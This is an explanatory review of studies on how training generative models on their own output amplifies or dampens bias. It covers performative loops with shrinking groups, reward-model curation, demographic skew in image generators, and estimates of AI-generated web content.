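If a chatbot often gives one group poor answers, members of that group may ask fewer questions and so supply less of the next model's training data. This is called disparity amplification, and Wyllie and colleagues simulated it with coloured digits. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added it to a loop in which language models learn from their own text. The models' writing became more one-sided, mainly because of this self-training, and there is little sign that the loss of questions made it worse. The groups were kinds of text, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news, so the experiments test a mechanism that could harm demographic groups but do not measure that harm.

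### How a group's questions disappear

"Performative" in the paper's title means that using a model changes the data it later meets. In the general version of the loop, each round has four steps:

1. The developer tests the current model on equal numbers of examples from an advantaged group and a disadvantaged one.
2. A formula turns the two scores into the disadvantaged group's share of the next round's questions.
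3. The developer draws human-written prompts from both groups in those proportions, and the current model answers them.
4. The next model trains on the prompts and answers.

Wang and colleagues had no data on how real users react, so in their main experiments they replaced step 2 with a fixed schedule that lowered the disadvantaged group's share regardless of the model's scores. In the news experiment, the share fell from 40% to 22% in three rounds. By the odds formula for unequal fitting, this is equivalent to disadvantaged users staying at 75% of the rate of advantaged users in each round. The experiments can therefore show how a shrinking group affects a model, but not whether a model's mistakes would make the group shrink.

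| Task | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Examples per round | Disadvantaged share | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing news articles | Right-leaning articles | Left-leaning articles | 5,000 | 40% → 22% | 3 |
| Answering instructions | Knowledge questions | Creative writing | 2,000 | 20% → 0% | 5 |
| Solving maths problems | School exams | Olympiads | 5,000 | 40% → 20% | 5 |

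According to the main text, 3,000 of the first 5,000 news examples are left-leaning articles, but the paper's table of datasets and the 40% starting share both imply 2,000.

Wang and colleagues measured "preference bias" on the first two tasks. For news, each model continued 1,000 articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and a classifier counted how many continuations leaned right. A neutral model would score about 50%. For instructions, they measured how strongly a model preferred non-creative qualities in an answer. All the raw scores lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and they rescaled them to fill the whole range, which makes small changes look large. For maths, they measured "disparate bias", the difference in accuracy between easy and hard problems.

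The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their weights were either reset in each generation ("retraining") or carried over ("incremental fine-tuning"). A company might use incremental fine-tuning if it had lost the right to use its original data.

### Preference bias rose, but not because the group shrank

The table shows the share of right-leaning continuations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The left-leaning share of the training data fell on the same schedule in all four loops.

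| Training text and regime | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text, incremental | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Human text, incremental | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Model's own text, retrained | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Human text, retrained | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

With incremental fine-tuning, bias rose by 15.5 points when the model was trained on its own text and by 3.9 when it was trained on human text, so most of the increase came from the synthetic text rather than the falling number of left-leaning articles. With retraining, the increases were 9.0 and 5.0 points.

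Declining text quality is unlikely to explain the whole rise in right-leaning articles. The political classifier was trained on human articles, so it might have misclassified poorer synthetic ones, and the coherence score fell from 2.54 to 2.28 in the first round of the incremental loop (clean text scores 3). But coherence then hardly changed, while the share of articles classified as right-leaning rose by another eight points.

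Wang and colleagues conclude that the performative step speeds up the growth of bias in incremental fine-tuning. Their comparison is with an ordinary loop that reuses the same prompts every round, so it changes two things at once. They also ran loops with fresh prompts and a constant group share, which isolate the effect of the shrinking group. With Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share changed as follows:

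| Prompts and group share | Left-leaning share starts at 40% | Left-leaning share starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, constant share | 58.0% → 70.6% | 64.2% → 67.0% |
| Fresh prompts, constant share | 58.0% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 67.8% |
| Fresh prompts, shrinking share | 58.0% → 74.0% | 64.2% → 69.3% |

The loop with the shrinking group ended slightly less biased than the loop with the constant group in the first column, but 1.5 points more biased in the second. With about 1,000 test articles, the standard error of each figure is roughly 1.4 points, so chance could explain both differences.

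Mixing in text from another model helped only partly. When half the synthetic text came from Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share in an incremental loop of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B still rose from 61.6% to 71.8%. Keeping all earlier data slowed the increase on the news task in some loops, but not in the incremental loop with Llama 2. The preference for non-creative answers also rose on the instruction task, but keeping all earlier data there kept bias close to its level with human data.

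The training method may matter more. In a preliminary test, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They chose the pairs by quality alone, yet the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% in the incremental loop and to 62.5% with retraining.

Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, which used a related design, also found a rightward political slant in GPT-2. The researchers traced this slant and model collapse to different sets of neurons.

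### Why the accuracy gap narrowed

On the maths task, disparate bias fell. Wang and colleagues show this in graphs without giving the figures, but they report that overall accuracy fell too. A gap can close in this way when the better-served group loses accuracy faster, as in this invented example:

| Round | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
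| 1 | 68% | 27% | 41 points |
| 2 | 56% | 24% | 32 points |
| 3 | 44% | 21% | 23 points |

The gap more than halves, although the model now solves fewer hard problems than before. Accuracy has less room to fall in a group where it is already low, so general damage to a model often narrows the gap and looks like progress. If people leave because of wrong answers, users who ask hard questions would still have a growing reason to leave. They would have less reason each round if people leave because others get better service, yet the fixed schedule kept removing their questions.

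The results for the two kinds of bias also come from different tasks and partly different models, so they don't show that a single model became more one-sided and more equal at the same time. This could still happen, because a model can drift towards one group's style while its answers get worse for everyone.

The shrinking share of hard problems slowed the loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but sped it up in the 7B version. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to changes in the training mix, but two models are too few to establish this.

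### A remedy that asks for more answers and keeps the best

To counter preference bias, Wang and colleagues generate several answers to each prompt, score them, and keep more of those from the disadvantaged group. The score is

score = fluency + 3 × similarity

Fluency runs from 0 to 1. Similarity is +1 if the answer is close enough to the human-written original and −1 if it isn't. An answer that passes the similarity test therefore always beats one that fails, and fluency only decides between answers with the same result. The algorithm then works as follows:

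1. Set the advantaged group's target to a quarter of its own prompts plus the number of disadvantaged prompts. The disadvantaged group gets the remaining places.
2. Generate four answers to each advantaged prompt, keep the best, and pick at random from these until the target is met.
3. Generate six or seven answers to each disadvantaged prompt and score them all.
4. Take the best answer to every disadvantaged prompt, then the second best, and so on until the places are full.
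5. Train the next model on the combined set.

In the last news round, 3,900 prompts are right-leaning and 1,100 are left-leaning. The formula gives right-leaning examples 2,075 places in the training set and left-leaning examples 2,925, which raises the left-leaning share from 22% to 58.5%. By the same arithmetic, the model must write about 23,300 answers instead of 5,000, and the developer must score each one.

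The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the news task, under both training regimes, the method reduced bias more than accumulation and three simpler ways of choosing answers did. On the instruction task, it came second to accumulation. They again give these results only as graphs.

The similarity test is a serious limitation because it requires a human-written answer to every prompt, and most questions to a chatbot have none. A developer who had those answers could train on them directly, and human text produced much less bias in the Llama 3.1 loops. The method also adds only answers, so, like the quotas in STAR, it cannot restore a group that has disappeared, as creative writing does by the fifth round of the instruction task.

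Wang and colleagues warn that a badly designed scoring rule could introduce bias of its own. This risk is greater when the score represents people's preferences, because people disagree about what they like.

### What theory predicts when raters disagree

Developers often choose synthetic data with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which output they will prefer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* analyses what happens when users choose one of several outputs and the next model trains only on their choices. If *r* is an output's reward and users choose from a very large number of options,

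new share = old share × e^*r* / average of e^*r*

Suppose 10% of outputs suit a minority's taste, and raters choose them over the others 45% of the time. The minority outputs' reward is then 0.2 lower, so the odds of a minority output are multiplied by 0.82 each round. After ten rounds, their share is 1.5%. The decline is slower when raters choose from fewer options. With pairs, the share after the first round is 9.1% instead of 8.3%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* also proves that adding real data in each round limits the shift towards high-reward outputs but does not remove it.

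The loop can avoid this decline if people with different preferences take turns selecting the data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which one group's reward decides a fixed fraction of the selections and another group's reward decides the rest. They prove that both kinds of output can survive, in shares close to those fractions, if the two groups want clearly different things and the model can already produce both.

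The guarantee is weakest for small groups. Suppose a minority decides 20% of the selections. Falahati and colleagues measure how strongly each group's reward favours the other group's outputs relative to its own with a "leakage" factor. If leakage is 0.1 in both directions, the minority's long-run share is between 11% and 22% under their bounds. If leakage is 0.2 or more, the lower bound is zero, so a minority that also quite likes the majority's favourite outputs could lose its own.

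The result also assumes that raters choose from a very large pool, whereas popular image generators typically offer four pictures. Suppose every rater picks a picture of the kind they prefer whenever one is available, and a minority makes 20% of the choices. With four options, the minority's preferred kind would fall from 20% of the output to 12%, 8% and then 6% in three rounds, because often none of the four pictures would be of that kind. With ten options, its share would settle at about 17%. In this simple case, a rare kind of output survives only if the number of options multiplied by the minority's fraction of the choices is greater than one.

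### Simulations with changing tastes and several models

People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that if all the training data is synthetic and chosen by users, an output with a large enough early advantage takes over completely. They then simulated this with an image generator and ten classes of object. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the output moved towards cats instead.

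When 90% of each training set was real data, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. But at the strength of preference used in their simulation, the proof applies only when fewer than about one in ten billion training examples are synthetic. They call this limit conservative, and the simulation is much better evidence for realistic mixtures.

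The researchers wanted to keep each of four rare classes above 8% of the output, and they assigned higher costs to real images of those classes. They protected the classes at a lower cost by choosing which real images to add.

| Real data | Part of training set | Cost per round | Shares of the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
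| Mix chosen for the target | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The classes were frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The same calculation could in principle protect a group of people, but the developer would need to know the group's share and set a minimum for it.

More human selection can also make a model fit its own users less well. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train partly on each other's output. They prove that, with enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. They also derive a formula for how extra human selection changes each model's expected reward in that state, and the change can be negative. Their worked example of a negative effect is unconvincing, because its numbers imply that repeated training would drive the models away from the stable state.

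Zhang and colleagues' image simulation is better evidence. It used two models, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. Each model was trained on half real data and half synthetic data selected by humans. Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 selected images to the first model's 8,000 training examples. This made the model fit its users' taste better when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but worse in a setting where that share was larger. A small community that selects data for its own model might have the same problem if most of that data came from a model built for the majority, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this with groups of people.

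### Reward models and demographic groups

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about people. They started with generated images of people from known racial and gender groups, paired with prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then repeatedly adjusted the random noise behind each image to raise its score from a reward model, without retraining the generator.

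With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the people initially classified as non-White ended up classified as White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its caption. People initially classified as White overwhelmingly stayed White. ImageReward also changed the depicted gender from female to male for more than 39% of women. With another reward model, PickScore, the rate of sexualised images rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, a harm that would be missed by measuring only each group's share of the images.

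Abdel Magid and colleagues found the same preferences when they used reward models to score existing sets of images that differed mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for prompts such as "dishonest". This suggests that the models favour images of White people in general, rather than associating White people with flattering descriptions. For occupations, the reward models tended to favour the gender more common in that job in the United States.

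The researchers classified the images by comparing CLIP's representation of each one with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. HPS is an adapted version of CLIP, so raising the HPS score may have pushed some images towards features that CLIP associates with White people without changing how the images look as much. The separate scoring tests, which don't depend on this classifier, support the direction of the result.

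Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that choosing training data with these reward models would favour the same groups. The size of the effect in a repeated training loop is unknown, because adjusting an image step by step can change the result far more than choosing among a few finished images.

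## Experiments that found no consistent amplification

Repeated training on generated images removed men from a set of celebrity faces and probably made women rarer in chest X-rays. Two studies from 2024 tested generated images under milder conditions, keeping human captions or original photographs in the training data. Bias rose on some measures, fell on others and often changed without a clear direction. Both studies measured how fairly models treat groups, but neither counted the groups in its generated images, so they can't show whether groups disappear.

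### Replacing photographs with generated versions

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, imitated a web that gradually fills with generated images. They used two collections of captioned pictures. COCO has captions that annotators wrote, while CC3M takes both its pictures and its texts from web pages. About 2.8 million of CC3M's images were still available. The procedure builds on *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (Hataya, Bao and Arai, 2022), which tested how generated images in the training data affect a model's performance. It had four steps:

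1. Give Stable Diffusion 1.5 each original caption as a prompt.
2. Replace a random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the photographs with the generated versions, but keep the captions.
3. Train new models on each of the six mixtures.
4. Test the models on real photographs for which annotators had recorded gender, age, ethnicity or skin tone.

Stable Diffusion never trained on the new images, so the experiment covers only one generation, however many photographs it replaces.

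On CC3M, the researchers trained OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with texts. They trained it three times on each mixture, averaged the results, and compared groups on three measures. Retrieval is the share of captions for which the model ranks the right image among its top five. Self-similarity is how alike the model's internal representations of a group's images are, and a high value suggests that the model was trained on too few varied examples of the group. Person preference is the share of a group's images that the model matches more closely with "a photo of a person" than with a description naming the group.

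The table shows the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. Retrieval and person preference are in percentage points, and self-similarity is on the paper's own scale.

| Measure and test photographs | Attribute | Gap, real images only | Gap, generated images only | Trend over the six mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CC3M | Gender | 1.2 | 0 | Fell |
| | Age | 2.9 | 4.9 | Rose |
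| | Skin tone | 1.4 | 2.0 | Level |
| | Ethnicity | 5.1 | 10.4 | Unclear |
| Retrieval, COCO | Gender | 1.1 | 0.6 | Unclear |
| | Skin tone | 0.9 | 1.2, in the other direction | Unclear |
| Self-similarity, FairFace | Gender | 0.42 | 0.20 | Fell |
| | Age | 2.00 | 0.63 | Fell |
| | Ethnicity | 1.22 | 0.82 | Unclear |
| Person preference, FairFace | Gender | 1.4 | 0 | Unclear |
| | Age | 9.1 | 8.4 | Unclear |
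| | Ethnicity | 3.4 | 7.0 | Unclear |

Chen and colleagues inferred the trends from their graphs, and even the clearer trends are uneven. For example, the gender gap in self-similarity tripled to 1.34 when 20% of the images were AI-generated, then shrank.

A narrower gap did not always mean that a group was better off. On CC3M, retrieval for women rose from 5.7% to 7.1% when 60% of the images were generated, matching the figure for men. With only generated images, the two groups were again equal, but at 5.1%, lower than either had been with real photographs. The age gap widened mainly because retrieval for adults fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. Older people, who already had the highest score, started and finished at 9.1%.

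The results for small groups are too noisy to show much. CC3M's test photographs include 318 people with darker skin, and the model found about 17 of them when trained on real images and 12 when trained on generated ones. The gap in percentage points between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people looks level, but retrieval for darker-skinned people went from 21% lower than for lighter-skinned people at the start to 35% lower at the end. With so few photographs, chance could explain that change. There were only 16 Middle Eastern people, so a rise in their score from 6.3% to 10.4% means the model found, on average, less than one more person.

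There was still bias even though the result was "unclear". In all six mixtures, OpenCLIP matched images of White people with "a photo of a person" more often than it did images of Black people, by about 2 to 9 points.

### Captions that reveal gender or skin tone

Chen and colleagues trained two captioning models, ClipCap and one they call Transformer, on COCO. They measured bias in the captions with a score called LIC. To compute it, they removed the words that directly reveal a person's gender or skin tone and trained a classifier to guess the attribute from what remained. The score is higher when the attribute is easier to guess from the model's captions than from human ones. They also counted captions that named the wrong gender.

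| Share of generated images | ClipCap: LIC, skin tone | ClipCap: LIC, gender | ClipCap: wrong gender | Transformer: LIC, skin tone | Transformer: LIC, gender | Transformer: wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.0% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 11.0% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.7% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 12.1% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.8% | 0.6 | 6.1 | 14.6% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 3.9 | 4.5% | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10.7% |
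| 80% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.6% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 11.1% |
| 100% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.1% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.2% |

ClipCap's skin-tone score almost tripled, while Transformer's returned to its starting value. Transformer's gender score doubled when 20% of the images were generated, then fell below its starting value, so comparing only the first and last scores would have missed the increase. The paper does not report how much these scores varied between runs, so it is hard to tell whether a peak is real or due to chance.

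ClipCap's caption quality fell only slightly as the share of generated images rose to 80%. Its score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, went from 105.0 to 102.4, then dropped to 84.6 when no real photographs remained.

Chen and colleagues offer two main explanations for the mixed results. One is that the original datasets were already so skewed that the generator's biases added little. COCO's validation photographs, for instance, include 7,466 images of men and 3,314 of women, and nine times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. The other is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in pictures of several people. A model can't learn much about gender or age from a blurred face, so the blurring might reduce those biases. Stable Diffusion also drew stereotyped images in response to some culturally specific words, which might increase ethnic bias.

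The researchers support these explanations with dataset counts and example pictures. They did not train on a balanced dataset or repeat the experiment with sharper faces, so both explanations remain conjectures. They also warn that later generators may stop blurring faces, which would remove any benefit from blurring.

### Adding generated images for up to ten generations

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran a true loop but kept the original images in the training data throughout. In each generation, they trained a new generator on the current dataset and added its images to a queue. They then trained classifiers and the next generator on the original images plus the queue. The queue had a capacity of three, evidently meaning three generations of images, and dropped the oldest when full. If each batch were as large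 as the original dataset, real images would make up a quarter of the mixture once the queue was full. The paper gives the actual ratio only as a symbol.

The researchers also filtered the generated images. People removed those that were easy to recognise as fake, and CLIP and the previous generation's classifier scored the images so that the researchers could discard the worst.

The loop ran for ten generations on two datasets and four on a third, with three runs of each experiment:

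- Colorized MNIST has handwritten digits in three colours, which the researchers spread either evenly or unevenly over the digits.
- CIFAR-20/100 groups 100 kinds of object into 20 classes of five subgroups each. The classifiers had to name only the class.
- Hard ImageNet has 15 classes in which the background strongly suggests the object, so a classifier can succeed without recognising the object itself.

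None of these experiments compared demographic groups. One of the 20 classes in CIFAR's standard grouping is people, with babies, boys, girls, men and women as its subgroups, but the paper reports averages over all the classes.

For the first two datasets, Zhang and colleagues calculated each subgroup's true positive rate and compared the rates in three ways. Equality of opportunity is 1 minus the average difference between pairs of subgroups, so a higher value is fairer. Maximum disparity is the largest difference between any two subgroups. Disparate impact uses ratios instead of differences, and a higher value is again fairer. The researchers also ranked the subgroups within each class by accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across all classes. On Hard ImageNet, they covered the object and measured how much accuracy fell. A large fall means the classifier had relied on the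 object rather than the background.

| Dataset | Accuracy over the generations | Bias over the generations |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, even colours | Rose for most models | Gaps narrowed slightly; the weakest subgroups gained with VGG-19 and ResNet-50 but lost with smaller models |
| Digits, uneven colours | Rose | Gaps narrowed; the weakest subgroups lost with VGG-19 but gained with AlexNet |
| CIFAR, trained from scratch | Fell by up to 20% for LeNet, the smallest model | Equality of opportunity and maximum disparity improved for all models; disparate impact worsened for LeNet |
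| CIFAR, pre-trained on ImageNet | Started higher but fell faster | Equality of opportunity and disparate impact worsened for more models |
| Hard ImageNet | Tended to fall, though smaller models gained in the first two generations | All models relied less on the background |

The results for CIFAR models trained from scratch are less favourable than they look. If a classifier's recognition rate falls from 80% to 55% for one subgroup and from 40% to 25% for another, the difference shrinks from 40 to 30 points, so equality of opportunity and maximum disparity both improve. But the weaker subgroup's rate drops from 50% of the stronger one's to 45%, so disparate impact worsens. LeNet's measures change in the same way, so the narrower differences between its subgroups may only reflect its falling accuracy, as with the maths models.

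The pre-trained models are a clearer case of amplification. ResNet-50 performed fairly well when it was trained from scratch, but its performance on its weakest subgroups fell substantially when it started from ImageNet weights. This matters because starting from pre-trained weights is common practice. However, the paper gives the initial learning rate as 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for its training method. If that is not a misprint, a rate that high could have damaged the pre-trained weights and made several of the models unstable.

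Zhang and colleagues found similar trends whether or not the colours were evenly spread at the start, and concluded that an initial bias does not make generated data much more harmful. This conclusion fits the average results better than it fits the results for the subgroups on which the models performed worst. With VGG-19, those subgroups improved in one case and got worse in the other, and with AlexNet the reverse happened.

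Most of these loops also never collapsed. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better, fell from 111.7 to 106.3 over ten generations for the evenly coloured digits and from 249.3 to 223.0 for the CIFAR images. The CIFAR images were poor from the start, which may explain the falling accuracy, but they did not keep deteriorating as the synthetic-only X-rays did. Only the Hard ImageNet images became much worse, with scores of 57.6, 50.9, 186.4 and 118.8. Because image quality stayed roughly stable in the digit and CIFAR experiments, they do not show how bias changes during collapse.

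### A conjecture about when bias grows

To explain why the results varied so much, Zhang and colleagues propose that each generation multiplies a model's bias by

*A* = (1 − γ)(1 + δ_D + δ_Q(1 − *q*) + δ_U*u*)

Here γ is the model's capacity to reduce bias, δ_D is the bias in the dataset, *q* is the quality of the generated images and *u* is how far the generator over-represents common examples. The constants δ_Q and δ_U set how much quality and over-representation matter. Bias grows if *A* is above 1 and shrinks if *A* is below 1.

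Suppose the three terms after the 1 in the second bracket add up to 0.2. A model with γ = 0.2 has *A* = 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and its bias falls by a third over ten generations. With γ = 0.1, *A* is 1.08 and the bias more than doubles. Small differences between models could therefore lead to opposite results.

The researchers call this a conjecture, and they did not measure its terms or fit it to their data. It is compatible with almost any outcome, because one can always choose values that put *A* on whichever side of 1 the outcome requires. It also predicts that a model with no bias will never acquire any. If δ_Q is positive, poorer images always increase bias, but the paper also suggests that they may reduce it by adding noise. Finally, the paper gives larger models such as VGG-19 a higher γ than smaller ones such as AlexNet. This is hard to reconcile with the results on the unevenly coloured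 digits, where AlexNet's weakest subgroups gained and VGG-19's lost.

There is also little reason to expect each classifier's bias to be a multiple of the last one's. Unlike in a label loop, an old classifier can affect a new one only by helping to filter the images.

### Which differences could explain the milder results

The two studies differ from the collapsing loops in several ways, but only some of these differences have experimental support as explanations.

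| Possible explanation | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions or labels hold the mix in place | Human captions | Class labels, which don't specify the subgroup | Conjecture |
| Real images remain | In all but the 100% mixture | In every generation | Tested in other loops |
| Only one round | Yes | No | Conjecture |
| The data were already biased | Yes | In some experiments | Partly tested on digits |

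Captions that state a person's gender could greatly limit how far the share of women falls. Suppose 40% of the people in a dataset are women, and 70% of captions state the person's gender, equally often for women and men. Even if the generator drew a man for all the remaining captions, women would still make up 0.7 × 40% = 28% of the images. That minimum would hold in every later round as long as the captions stayed the same and the generator followed them. Such captions play the same role as the fraction of real data in the earlier model of sharpening. The X-ray generator took no prompts, so it had no comparable limit on how far its mix of patients could shift. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of captions directly by removing the gender words and repeating the experiment.

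Keeping real images in the training data is the best-supported explanation for the lack of consistent amplification. When Wyllie and colleagues added real digits to their loops, and when He and colleagues made half of each training set real X-rays, much of the damage to accuracy, fairness or the balance of the sexes disappeared. But this can't explain why Chen and colleagues saw no consistent increase in bias even when no real photographs were left.

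These experiments might have found no consistent amplification because they ran only one round, which gave small biases no chance to build up. But much of the gender bias in the photo-labelling and biography experiments appeared in the first generation, so one round can be enough to reveal a strong effect.

The idea that existing bias hides any further increase has the weakest support. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing it by comparing even and uneven colours, and the average gaps behaved similarly in both. However, their generators learned only from the digits, while Stable Diffusion brought biases from a much larger collection of web images. Those biases may or may not match a new dataset's.

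### How much of the web is synthetic

How realistic the mixtures are depends partly on how much generated material developers now collect. The best estimates are for text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and found that by mid-2025 a model had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites. Crawlers also collect older pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), published by Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of all English pages sampled in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew notes that these are not a random subset of the web.

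Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages and corrected for their AI detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages, but 11.6% on the sites most central in the web's network of links. The overall share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025.

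The figures of 10% and 32.8% for English pages come from the same web archive, Common Crawl, a month apart, and both teams used the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues also allowed for AI text that the detectors missed and excluded pages with little text, which probably explains part of the difference. The share of English text that is AI-generated is therefore quite uncertain, but mixtures with 20% or 40% generated data are much closer to it than full replacement is. A developer who favoured well-connected sites might collect less AI text.

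These figures don't carry over to images, which both 2024 studies used. Dolezal and colleagues say that web-scale estimates for other media are still urgently needed, and the available figures cover single platforms:

- *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found synthetic images or video in about 25% of TikTok search results and 4.9% of Instagram results in Spain, Germany and Poland.
- *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12% of the images in election posts on X as AI-generated.
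- PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) gives the highest figure, which Adobe disputes.

All these shares are below half, so for such sources Chen and colleagues' mixtures with 20% or 40% generated images are more realistic than those with 60% or more.

### What developers filter and add

Developers may not train a model on all the data they collect. In *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on one of its image generators, Google says that it removes AI-generated images from the training data so that the model doesn't learn their flaws or biases. If a fifth of the collected images were synthetic and a filter caught 90% of them without discarding real ones, about 2.4% of the remaining images would be synthetic. If it caught half, the figure would be 11%. Watermarks could make filtering easier, but Hataya and colleagues found that some image-generation software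 lets users switch them off.

Google also paired each image with both its original caption and synthetic captions written by its Gemini models. Chen and colleagues did nearly the reverse, pairing human captions with synthetic images. Google's approach could remove some of the protection that human captions provide. For example, if the vision-language models that called most hairdressers male wrote captions for real photographs, they would repeat that error, and a filter for synthetic images would not catch it. Google's description dates from August 2024, so its current practice may be different.

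Chen and colleagues trained OpenCLIP on fewer than 3 million image-text pairs, compared with about 400 million for the original CLIP, and they say the effect on larger training runs remains uncertain. Each of their mixtures also contained images from only one generator, while the web contains images from many. Some generators produce too many men and others too many women, so their gender biases might partly cancel out, but they all produce too few older adults, and that bias would not cancel out.
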